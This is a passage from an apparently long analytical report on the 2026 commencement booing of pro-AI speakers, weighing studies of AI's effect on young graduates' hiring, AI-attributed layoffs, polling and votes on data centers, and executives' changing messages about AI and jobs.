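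These figures mostly describe people who graduated between about 2020 and 2025. Poleg's *Recent Graduate Underemployment*, which charts the New York Fed's series, shows that about four in ten employed recent graduates were still underemployed by June 2026, when the new class was looking for work. National unemployment was 4.0% in November, but hiring had stalled and payrolls had shrunk by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). That combination is hard on graduates, who have to wait for a first job while people who already have jobs stay in them.

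Recent graduates' job troubles also began too early for AI to have started them. JBizNews counted five straight years in which recent graduates' unemployment rate exceeded the national rate, so they had fallen behind by 2022. ChatGPT didn't come out until November of that year. AI could still have made things worse since then.

### The 19% gap

The best-known evidence that AI is to blame comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, which handles payroll for more than 26 million American workers. They kept only firms that appeared in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026, then sorted the remaining 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees by age and occupation.

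To estimate which occupations AI could affect, they took existing ratings of how well large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could handle each task in an occupation and combined them into one score per occupation. They then ranked the occupations by score and divided them into five groups. Software development, for example, is in the most exposed group, while construction has low exposure.

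Finally, they found that from November 2022 to June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three.

To illustrate with round numbers, if exposed and less exposed jobs had each employed 1,000 young people in November 2022, exposed jobs would employ 890 by June 2026 and less exposed jobs would employ 1,100. If exposed jobs had kept pace, they would also employ 1,100. The shortfall of 210 is 19% of 1,100.

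This can happen without anyone being fired. Someone who was 24 in November 2022 had left the age group by June 2026, so the number falls whenever employers hire too few newcomers to replace those who age out. This seems to have happened. Young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, but the rate at which firms hired young people into those jobs fell behind the rate for other jobs.

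The figure also doesn't mean that 19% of young people lost work to AI. Employment of the whole age group fell by only 1.9%, because growth in the less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline in the exposed ones. The gap can appear even when total employment hasn't changed. If, in the same illustration, 100 people who would have written advertising copy deliver parcels instead, exposed jobs fall to 900, other jobs rise to 1,100, and the gap is 18%. The would-be copywriters are still worse off, but they would be underemployed rather than unemployed.

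Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI. If customers had simply stopped wanting the work these occupations do, employment of experienced staff should have fallen too.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues also compared how people use AI in each occupation, using Anthropic's data on requests to Claude, which separates tasks users hand over entirely from tasks they work on with the AI. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users tended to hand tasks over, with no such decline where they mostly worked with the AI. The link between handing tasks over and falling employment was much weaker for workers in their late twenties and close to zero for those over 50. This is probably the study's best evidence that AI itself is involved, since it is hard to see why high interest rates or the pandemic would produce this pattern.

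One possible reason is that language models are good at knowledge that can be written down and taught in a classroom, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. A senior accountant also knows from experience which client always sends the wrong figures. If AI replaces classroom knowledge and makes experience more valuable, employers would keep the accountant and postpone hiring her assistant. The payroll data fit this account, but the researchers call that support "purely suggestive".

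The gap has also grown, from 15% in the data for July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Brynjolfsson said in Fortune that removing the whole tech industry made little difference and that "you still get this effect."

### Doubts about the size of the gap

The gap looks far smaller in national data. In the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey by the Census Bureau, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 2.2 percentage points less between 2022 and 2024 than in the least exposed fifth, and the true difference could easily have been zero. The same comparison in the ADP data gives 13.2 points. ADP's clients in the study may not be typical, because they are larger than the average firm and have more staff in exposed occupations. Some jobs lost at those firms could also have reappeared at smaller ones.

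The two sources give similar results, however, for professional, information and financial services, where the gap is 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration. The 19% figure therefore does not represent the whole economy well, but the decline seems real in the office jobs where many graduates hope to start.

Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum compared firms instead of occupations, using résumés and job advertisements covering 62 million workers at 285,000 firms, according to AI World. They counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate AI into its work. From early 2023, adopters hired far fewer junior staff while their number of senior staff kept growing. The change came so soon after ChatGPT's release that it casts doubt on AI as the cause, and firms that adopt AI early may also be the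 ones that hired too many people in 2021. Still, SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, noted that several other researchers had found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the US and the UK.

### France and Canada

*Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, the French central bank, found the same pattern in hiring but no sign of falling employment overall. It found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI could do or assist with the tasks. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. The drop matters in France because landlords and banks often ask to see a permanent contract.

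Fewer contracts ended too, and firms that reported heavy use of AI employed about as many people in total as other firms. Fewer departures may have reduced hiring without reducing total employment. If 15 people leave an office of 100 each year, it must hire 15 to stay the same size. If only ten leave, it hires ten, and a third of the openings disappear without any job cuts. A graduate looking for work would notice this long before it appeared in the employment figures. But fewer departures wouldn't explain why hiring fell more in exposed occupations, unless departures also fell more there.

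In November 2026, however, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as MoneySense reported in *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). An earlier Statistics Canada study, Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (January 2026), found that employment had generally grown since November 2022, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI.

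The Bank of Canada nevertheless found that unemployed people had more trouble getting work in highly exposed occupations. The estimated gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025, according to The Logic. The rate at which people lost or left jobs hardly differed.

Both Canadian results can be right, because employment in an occupation can grow while unemployed people find it harder to get in, particularly if fewer workers leave. The Bank's comparison also starts before the pandemic, so AI need not have caused all of the change, as the Bank's researchers acknowledged.

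### Rival explanations

Higher interest rates are an obvious alternative explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing discourages firms from expanding. But occupations that react strongly to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. When Brynjolfsson and his colleagues allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to rates, the shortfall in young people's employment barely changed. The shortfall also kept growing after rates started to fall. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it could miss the effect of higher rates on software firms or advertising agencies.

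Employers may also have been correcting the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022. Occupations exposed to AI did unusually well early in the pandemic, when much office work could continue from home. Young people's employment in these occupations, relative to others, rose by about 13 points from its 2018–2019 level, then fell back to roughly that level by November 2022. It has since fallen by about another 17 points, further than a simple correction should have taken it.

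There is no sign that jobs exposed to AI had an unusually large number of workers in their late twenties by 2026, as one would expect if firms had earlier hired too many young people and still needed few newcomers years later. Employment growth among workers aged 26 to 30 was, if anything, slightly weaker in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed.

Growing competition among graduates is harder to dismiss, but it can explain only some of the graduate unemployment rate, not the 19% gap. In a 2025 analysis reported by NewsNation, researchers at the consultancy Oxford Economics blamed graduate unemployment on a shift in tech hiring combined with "strong labor supply growth". More applicants for the same number of jobs would mean more unemployed graduates, but would not by itself reduce the number of young people whom firms employ. If anything, employers with more candidates to choose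 from should hire more people or pay them less, whereas the payrolls showed fewer young employees and little change in starting pay.

Remote work is the most serious alternative explanation. Managers find it harder to train beginners remotely, so firms that allow remote work may prefer to hire experienced people. New York Fed researchers attributed 64% of the increase in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, according to The Daily Upside. Average unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025, so remote work would account for about 0.4 of the 0.6 points. By that estimate, AI could have caused at most the remaining 0.2 points. However, the later period includes most of a year before ChatGPT existed, so it is a weak test of AI's effect by 2026.

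Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler tested both explanations, AI and remote work, together using 243 million hiring records from four English-speaking countries. The AI effect largely disappeared once they allowed for remote work, according to HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tried to follow the same method with ADP's payrolls and found that AI exposure still predicted a smaller share of young people among new hires. They also found a gap in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The disagreement may come from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements rather than payrolls.

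The two causes are difficult to separate because they affect many of the same jobs. Remote jobs usually consist of messages and files, which AI can also work with. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) made this connection when it reported a 28% fall in junior hiring for French office jobs.

The table below shows how much the American estimate depends on such choices. It compares employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with growth in the least exposed fifth, at firms in the data since 2018. The margins of error are calculated from the standard errors Brynjolfsson and his colleagues published.

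| What the estimate allows for | Shortfall in the most exposed jobs | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 points | ±7.1 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points | ±8.0 |
| Remote work | 15.2 points | ±9.0 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points | ±10.4 |
| All three | 8.0 points | ±11.2 |

Of the three factors, education changes the estimate by far the most. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees halves it, and after adjusting for all three factors it might be zero. Jobs exposed to AI tend to be graduate jobs, and in the least exposed fifth, no occupation has more than 35% graduates. This makes an effect of AI hard to distinguish from anything else that may have hurt graduates after 2022, such as learning lost while classrooms were closed. But adjusting for education could also remove part of AI's real effect, if AI is replacing the knowledge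 that colleges teach.

The clearest evidence that exposure to AI affects young people's employment comes from occupations with few graduates, which most of the people booing in Orlando and Tucson were not hoping to enter. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment declined overall, but high exposure made much less difference. This weakens the case for blaming AI for graduates' problems in particular.

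A general reluctance to hire may matter more than anything specific to jobs exposed to AI. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, found that hiring was depressed across industries, including those that employ few young graduates. A hiring freeze hurts newcomers most, even if it applies to everyone equally, because people who already have jobs don't need to be hired. In September 2026, *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (Hale, 2026) covered another report that AI was not the main or only cause of graduate unemployment.

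Together, the studies suggest that most of the weakness in the graduate job market would exist without AI, and that AI has probably made it worse in some office occupations. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured an effect of AI. Their tests are consistent with anything from a small contribution by AI to a large one.

AI can also make looking for a job harder without replacing anybody, so a graduate who gets no replies could be right to blame it. The master's student at Davis who applied for 500 jobs used Claude to tailor her applications, and her competitors could do the same. When everyone applies for more jobs, each application is less likely to succeed, and employers have more reason to use software to reject people. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI may also lead employers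 to advertise more jobs they have little intention of filling.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, or about 0.3% of the roughly 1.7 million people American employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month.

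The count depends on what companies say, and they have reasons to exaggerate AI's role. A chief executive who credits AI can present layoffs as progress, which investors may reward, instead of admitting to weak sales or overhiring. Companies that sell AI can also use their own layoffs to advertise their products. DG Trésor, the economics department of the French finance ministry, concluded that AI is sometimes a pretext for layoffs with other causes.

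The reasons for layoffs can be unclear, as Amazon's cuts show. The Globe and Mail opinion article *Employment numbers don’t yet show a link* said the company blamed AI for eliminating 30,000 jobs. When Amazon announced the first 14,000 of those cuts in October 2025, its head of human resources mentioned AI as a reason to run a leaner company. But a few days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive, told investors that the reason was culture and that the cuts were not really driven by AI, at least not yet.

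Some layoffs fall between using AI as a pretext and replacing workers with it. A company may cut staff because it expects AI to do their work next year, or because it needs the money to buy AI chips. In both cases, people lose their jobs because of AI before it does any of their work. Conversely, an employer that wants to avoid bad publicity might call an AI-related layoff a restructuring. Nobody knows how far such understatement offsets the layoffs falsely blamed on AI.

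Layoff figures don't measure the main problem for new graduates, which is reduced hiring. A company that used to hire 20 trainees a year and now hires 12 has laid nobody off, so the reduction doesn't appear in the figures. The figures could therefore exaggerate AI's effect on existing staff and still be almost useless for judging graduates' chances of finding a job.

### Writing, design, media and journalism

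Many of the graduates who explained their booing wanted to work in fields that the employment studies cover poorly. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues mainly counted full-time employees on company payrolls. Illustrators, video editors and writers often start with freelance work or short contracts, so that data does not show when clients stop commissioning them.

Freelance websites provide more direct evidence. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu studied job advertisements on a large online marketplace before and after ChatGPT's release. Within eight months, advertisements for work AI could easily automate, such as writing and coding, had fallen by 21% relative to those for work that depended more on manual skills. After image generators appeared, advertisements for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17%. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found a smaller effect on the freelance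 site Upwork, where writers and others in occupations exposed to AI won about 2% fewer contracts and earned about 5% less a month.

These studies have an advantage over the payroll comparisons, because the drop came soon after particular products appeared, and interest rates would not affect logo design and data entry differently. But freelance sites handle many small, cheap tasks, which are the easiest to give to a chatbot. A client who no longer pays $30 for a product description might still employ a copywriter for a national campaign.

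Some evidence of AI's effect on design and marketing jobs comes from outside freelancing. Fortune reported that Goldman Sachs saw AI holding down employment in marketing and graphic design, as well as in customer service and parts of tech. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues also repeated their comparison using a measure of exposure to image generation, which is more relevant to designers than ratings of language models. They again found falling employment among young people in the most exposed jobs. Lubin's fear that companies would replace artists therefore has more support than the national unemployment figures suggest.

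Journalism was losing jobs long before ChatGPT. Pew Research Center found that the number of people working in American newsrooms fell by 26% between 2008 and 2020, and by more than half at newspapers. This was mainly because print declined and advertising moved to companies such as Google and Facebook. AI may now be adding to the losses by doing some routine writing and answering questions that readers once went to news sites for. Strouble thought AI had compromised his career path, but it would be very difficult for him to tell how much of the damage was new.

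Film and television also lost jobs for reasons other than AI. Studios ordered fewer series after the streaming boom ended, and the strikes of 2023 stopped much of Hollywood's production for months. A graduate who could not find editing work in 2026 was competing with experienced people who had lost their jobs for these reasons. The Economic Policy Institute noted that the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting and film as well as software, employs only 2.3% of young college graduates. The sector is therefore a poor explanation for graduate unemployment nationally, but the figure does little to show how likely a film graduate is to find work. Music graduates are also vulnerable, since demos and session work are among the easiest jobs to replace with AI.

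### First jobs and mass unemployment

Fear of mass unemployment had little support in the data by late 2026. Total employment at the firms in the ADP study grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and it grew by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Jobs exposed to AI made up about 57% of employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, and they then shrank by 11%, a loss of about six in every 100 jobs the age group held. That group is less than a tenth of the workers in the study. By a rough estimate, then, even if AI caused the whole decline, the missing jobs would equal less than 0.7% of all jobs in the study, and most of them were matched by jobs in growing occupations that young people could enter instead.

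A loss that is small nationally can still be serious for the people it affects, and a bad start to a career can reduce earnings for years. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadian men who left college in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first than they would have otherwise, and that the loss took around ten years to fade. Many recovered by moving from small, low-paying firms to better ones. If AI keeps employers from hiring juniors for longer than a recession lasts, graduates may take longer to make that move.

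Graduates therefore had good reason to worry about getting a first job in their field, and weaker but still reasonable grounds to partly blame AI. Jason Gansham claimed that AI was eliminating the entry-level jobs his classmates were about to apply for. That is too strong for the market as a whole, but fair for some parts of it, such as small commissions for writers and designers.

The problem may not stay confined to beginners. The payroll data end in June 2026 and reflect only how employers used the AI they had by then. If AI learns to handle more of what experienced workers know, the comparison between young and old workers will no longer be reassuring. The first sign might be a similar employment gap among people in their thirties, which does not appear in the study.

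## Whether the boos marked a turning point

By late May 2026, commentators were treating the boos as a sign of where the country was heading. Those who saw a turning point often conflated three claims: that people had already soured on AI, that the boos made this visible, and that the boos changed something. Polls taken before May can test the first claim. The third is harder to show because it requires some reason to think that later events would have gone differently without the boos.

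### How commentators read the boos

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thought the students were speaking for the wider public. If so, older people and people without degrees should have shared their view. Gizmodo suggested that unplanned booing at commencements was a "crude barometer" of the populist trends that would define the next decade or so of politics.

Gizmodo's example was Janis Besler Heaphy, a newspaper publisher who urged graduates in Sacramento in December 2001 to be vigilant about privacy and liberty. The crowd booed her. But Congress had passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, seven weeks earlier, so the direction of politics was already clear. Boos can also be a poor guide to later public opinion. In May 2003 a crowd at Rockford College in Illinois booed the reporter Chris Hedges for criticising the invasion of Iraq,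 and about two years later roughly half of Americans told Gallup that the invasion had been a mistake.

Media scholar Nolan Higdon thought the students were resisting corporate hype. In *Artificial Hype, Authentic Resistance* (2026), he wrote that they were loudly booing references to AI, "As they should." The essay *Why New College Graduates Keep Booing AI Boosterism and Inevitability Rhetoric* (2026) pointed to disappearing entry-level jobs, rather than contrarianism, radicalism or impulse, to explain the reaction. If the graduates objected more to the sales talk than to the software, people would probably keep using AI while refusing what its sellers ask of them.

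Parry Headrick, who works in public relations, thought the executives had misjudged their audience and that better words would have helped. Mantella, Grand Valley State's president, developed this argument in her essay on Wozniak's speech. She distinguished "labor", the tasks a machine can take over, from "talent", which includes judgment, building trust and knowing which question to ask. In her view, the booed speakers had treated the graduates as labor, while Wozniak had treated them as talent. She thought the graduates were objecting to that attitude, not to technology.

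Part of her evidence is weaker than it looks. She cited New York Fed figures in which art history graduates were more likely to be employed than computer engineering graduates, but nearly half of the art history graduates in those figures were underemployed, against about one in six of the computer engineers. Many of the art history graduates presumably had jobs that made little use of the talents she was praising. Her argument can still be tested, because it implies that hostility should ease when executives change how they talk.

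Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute, a think tank in Virginia, defended the speakers most bluntly. In *Shame on the College Delinquents Who Mock AI Commencement Speakers*, he called booing "a swinish act" that showed disrespect to classmates who wanted to listen. He argued that AI could help cure diseases and grow more food, and that it offered plenty of good jobs, such as data scientist, which has median pay of $112,590.

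He has a point about the classmates, since a graduate who wanted to hear Schmidt could do nothing about the noise. His example of a good job is less helpful, because the median covers data scientists of all ages and government forecasters expected only about 23,000 openings a year for them. American colleges award around two million bachelor's degrees a year. Gizmodo made a better case for the speakers while attacking Borchetta, conceding that he was honest and, on his own terms, "not wrong" about whom the economy rewards.

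The Verge sympathised with the graduates but warned that much of their anger was spreading on platforms that reward engagement and short cycles of "paralyzing rage". If the clips mattered mainly because of those platforms, the anger should have faded within weeks or stayed online.

### Opinion before the first boo

In March, two months before the boos, 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data center near them, including 48% who strongly opposed it, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant, and opposition to one had never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001.

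Total opposition to data centers did not differ meaningfully by age, race, education or income. That supports Kreps on this question, although the public held this view before any graduate booed. NBC's poll that month also found that far more voters viewed AI negatively than positively. Local campaigns began even earlier. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) described a fight that Black environmental organisers had been waging for years.

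The industry had noticed too. In mid-April, three weeks before Caulfield spoke, Fortune (2026) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was asking people to tone down their messages about AI, saying that "some of the conversation out there is not necessarily responsible."

The first claim is therefore well supported, which makes the third harder to prove, because much of what seems to have resulted from the boos may already have been under way.

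### What the clips made visible

The clips drew far more attention than polls had. By May 19, Axios had named the booing in *The new college graduation ritual* (2026). AllSides' *College Students 'Boo' Graduation Speeches Mentioning AI* (2026) compared coverage from across the political spectrum and found some sympathy for the graduates on both sides. A writer for ZeroHedge, which leans right, thought it "understandable" that young people hated AI. Fast Company, which leans left, reported that some observers found the boos "specious" because students use AI so much.

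Brad Smith's response is probably the best evidence that influential people learned something new from the clips. In his June essay for Microsoft, he called the graduates' reactions a "powerful wake-up call for the tech sector" and wrote that people would insist on a say in how AI is used. Microsoft had found the country's highest rates of AI adoption in counties with large college towns, and he thought companies should take notice when a technology's users complain about it. Smith could have read the NBC poll in March. He may have wanted an occasion for an essay he was going to write anyway, but he evidently expected the boos to persuade his readers more than a poll result would.

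The clips also gave a distorted picture. Of the 25 or more graduating classes in Schlott's count that heard about AI, only three are known to have loudly booed a speaker's claims about it. Some of the others heard speakers attack AI, so the share of pro-AI speeches that were booed was higher than three in 25, though probably still well below half. According to AllSides, people close to Schmidt told the New York Post that a minority of students had booed him and that others thanked him for coming. They had a motive to play down the booing, but their account may be true. Mind Matters' *AI Got Booed Off the Stage* (2026) also pointed out that crowds booed speakers that season for several reasons.

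In *Three Thoughts on Booing AI at Commencements*, Krause (2026) argued that students had not suddenly started to hate AI and that their feelings about it were complex and contradictory, like his own. Booing could not express those mixed feelings. It did make a widespread mood visible, but someone who saw only the clips would have thought graduates more united, and more likely to heckle, than they were.

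### Data centers over the summer

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed Americans in February and March, before the ceremonies, and again from June 16 to July 19, when it polled 1,320 adult citizens. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition to new data centers in respondents' areas rose from 49% to 61% between the two surveys, while support fell from 21% to 14%.

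The spring figure looks much lower than Gallup's 71%, mainly because Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed construction. Among those who took a side, 70% opposed it in the spring, close to Gallup's result, and 81% did in the summer.

General opinion of AI stayed about the same. In the spring, 42% expected it to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, and in the summer 39% did, a difference small enough to be chance. In both surveys, about two-thirds thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

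This doesn't fit well with the idea that the boos changed minds. The graduates booed claims about AI in general, and opinion of AI in general did not change. Opinion shifted on data centers, which none of the booed lines mentioned. Local disputes over particular sites are a more likely cause of that shift. On May 23, for instance, protesters gathered at the Utah Capitol to oppose a proposed data center of about 40,000 acres, as pictured in Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI*.

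Only the age breakdown might suggest a link to the graduates. Opposition in Annenberg's summer survey was highest among adults under 30, at 70%, and fell to 57% among those aged 65 and over, whereas Gallup had found no real difference by age in March. Opposition may have grown more among young people than among older people between the two surveys. But the two pollsters asked different questions, and a sample of 1,320 contains only a couple of hundred people under 30.

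Higdon's reading fits these figures better. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. Yet 60% of heavy users opposed a local data center, almost as many as the 64% of non-users who did. Many people apparently like AI but don't want a data center near them. Individual heavy users were the least sceptical, which contradicts the claim in GovTech's opinion article *What Graduation Ceremonies Prove About AI Skepticism* that some of the most intense scepticism came from those who use AI most. That claim may still be true of young people as a generation.

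Most opponents of data centers have different reasons from the graduates who booed. In an April Gallup poll, half of the opponents mentioned the use of resources, with 18% naming water and 18% energy. About one in five mentioned traffic or other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned higher bills or other costs. Most of the remaining reasons were concerns about AI itself. A homeowner can vote against a data center because of its water use without having any opinion of chatbots.

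### The November elections

The opposition continued. On November 3, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it.

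Democrats who had campaigned against the building boom also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. All three promised moratoriums on new construction, according to *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott, even though he had told the state's environmental regulator in September to stop issuing permits for data centers. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat there, wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centers that is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

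The ballot measures are the clearest evidence, because voters decided the question directly. But such measures tend to appear where opponents have already organised, so 40 out of 41 overstates how the whole country would vote. An NBC News exit poll is a better guide to that: 76% of voters said they would oppose a data center in their community. The governors' races are weaker evidence, since Democrats did well that night for many reasons. In the same exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but people can name several major factors, and the result does not show that any of these voters switched sides.

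Krause wrote in May that AI might become a campaign issue in 2026 and almost certainly would in 2028, and advised people to vote instead of booing. It became one in 2026. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, now expects "a much bigger AI earthquake" in American politics within a few years. Six months of evidence suggests that Gizmodo's barometer pointed in the right direction. But Gallup's March survey was a better basis for a forecast than the clips alone, because it identified the issue.

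The reasons people gave in November were also mostly local. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) listed electricity costs, land use and local control. Matthew Rodriguez, a community organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural Texans had noticed the people closing their schools were giving billions to data centers. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thought many Americans now judged data centers by the experience of living near one.

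She also mentioned anger at the power of technology companies, which the voters and the graduates do share. People in both groups felt that somebody richer had made a decision about their lives without asking them. The voters could act on that anger through a ballot measure. In May, The Verge had suggested the data center movement as an example of the organised action that Penny Oliver, the George Mason graduate, hoped for.

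It is much less clear that graduates went on to join that movement. The evidence of youth organising is mostly anecdotal. For example, Austin Burkett, the New York University graduate, was encouraged by high school students who had written a play about AI's environmental problems. The November figures cover voters of all ages. There seems to be no published study of whether students who booed or watched the clips were more likely to campaign or vote.

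### A softer message from executives

Executives changed how they talked about AI and jobs during 2026, and some of the changes were striking.

| Executive | Earlier message | Message in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Lehane, OpenAI | Be "straight up" about who may be displaced (2025) | Some of the talk is not "responsible" (April) |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs (2025) | Companies could do more with AI instead of cutting staff (May) |
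| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop" (2023) | "Delighted to be wrong" about entry-level office jobs (May) |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | Most white-collar tasks "fully automated" within 12 to 18 months (early 2026) | "I said 'tasks'", which "does not mean jobs" (June) |

The timing makes it hard to credit the graduates with the shift. Lehane spoke before any of the boos. In June, Gizmodo dated the shift to "the last few months" and tied it to bad polls and the success of local campaigns against data centers. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) mentioned another motive, the expected sale of OpenAI and Anthropic shares to the public. A company about to sell shares has reason to sound less frightening to customers and regulators, regardless of what happens at commencements.

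The change was not universal either. In late May, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labor on a very large scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026).

Tech Brew left open whether the executives had really changed their minds or were limiting the damage. Altman's statement is defensible, since total employment had held up better than some of his earlier remarks implied. But the gap in young people's employment that Brynjolfsson and his colleagues measured kept growing as the executives became more cheerful, which makes it less likely that they had simply changed their minds.

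This retreat also makes it harder to argue that the graduates were refusing to hear a useful truth. Within weeks of the ceremonies, some of the people with the most information about AI were withdrawing or qualifying their forecasts, which suggests that graduates were right not to treat every confident forecast from the industry as settled. The retreat doesn't prove the booed speakers wrong, because Caulfield, Borchetta and Schmidt had predicted sweeping change, not mass unemployment.

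Smith is the clearest example of an executive who responded to the graduates themselves. He blamed part of the trouble on his own industry, and Axios' *Microsoft's Brad Smith on AI-era jobs* (2026) reported his complaint that technology leaders' grandiose warnings were alienating Americans. He advised individuals to divide their work into tasks AI can do, tasks they can do with AI, and tasks only people can do. He suggested that anyone whose tasks fall almost entirely in the first group should consider another line of work.

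The Next Web's *Microsoft’s president responds to the AI backlash with a 3,000-word essay* (2026) objected that Smith had acknowledged the graduates' concerns and then told them to adapt, without announcing any change in policy. The objection is fair, since he wrote that AI should strengthen human expertise but made no promise about how many graduates Microsoft would hire. In July, a month after the essay, Microsoft eliminated 4,800 roles, though its chief people officer said that AI was not replacing them.

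By August other companies were choosing their words just as carefully. Etsy's chief executive said its 220 job cuts "weren't driven by AI", and Patreon's said much the same about a 20% staff cut, according to Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026). An Etsy spokesperson confirmed the wording was deliberate. Advisers were telling executives not to turn layoffs into "an AI victory lap". Meanwhile, AI was the most commonly cited reason for job cuts in July for the fifth month in a row, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Employers had attributed nearly 113,000 of the cuts announced so far that year to AI, about 24% of the total.

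Hostility toward AI had not started to ease by then, though it should have if Headrick and Mantella were right that better words were the remedy. In a CBS News and YouGov poll in mid-August, 61% of adults expected AI to mean fewer economic opportunities for most people and 21% expected more. A few months of softer language may be too short a test, and Lisa Su's reception at MIT suggests that a considerate speech can still go better than a taunting one. But while layoffs continue, people have little reason to feel reassured when told that AI is not replacing anyone.

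The record firmly links the boos to Smith's essay. The boos may also have made companies more cautious in later layoff announcements, but those companies had plenty of other reasons for caution. There is much stronger evidence that company policy, public opinion and the November votes were already responding to other pressures than that the boos changed any of them.

### AI use and the universities

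AI adoption kept growing after the ceremonies, and the boos did not start a boycott. In Annenberg's summer survey, 59% of Americans had used AI at least a few times in the past month, and 34% had used it many times or almost every day. Smith, using a different measure, put regular use at 31.3% of working-age Americans. The continued growth fits Higdon's distinction between using AI and accepting what its promoters say about it. But it is weak evidence of enthusiasm, since students and employees often feel they have no choice.

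Universities also seem to have carried on much as before. There are no prominent reports of a university ending a partnership with an AI company because graduates booed. Oakland University's AI name reader drew complaints in October, five months after the failure in Glendale.

Students at Princeton had more success with a smaller demand. Each graduating class there designs its own "beer jacket", and a popular design for the class of 2026 was made with the help of AI. After a student petition, the class officers rejected it, Smith wrote, and the graduates wore jackets labelled "100 percent human" instead. The officers could make that decision themselves, whereas graduates at most universities have no power over software contracts and little or no say in who speaks at commencement.
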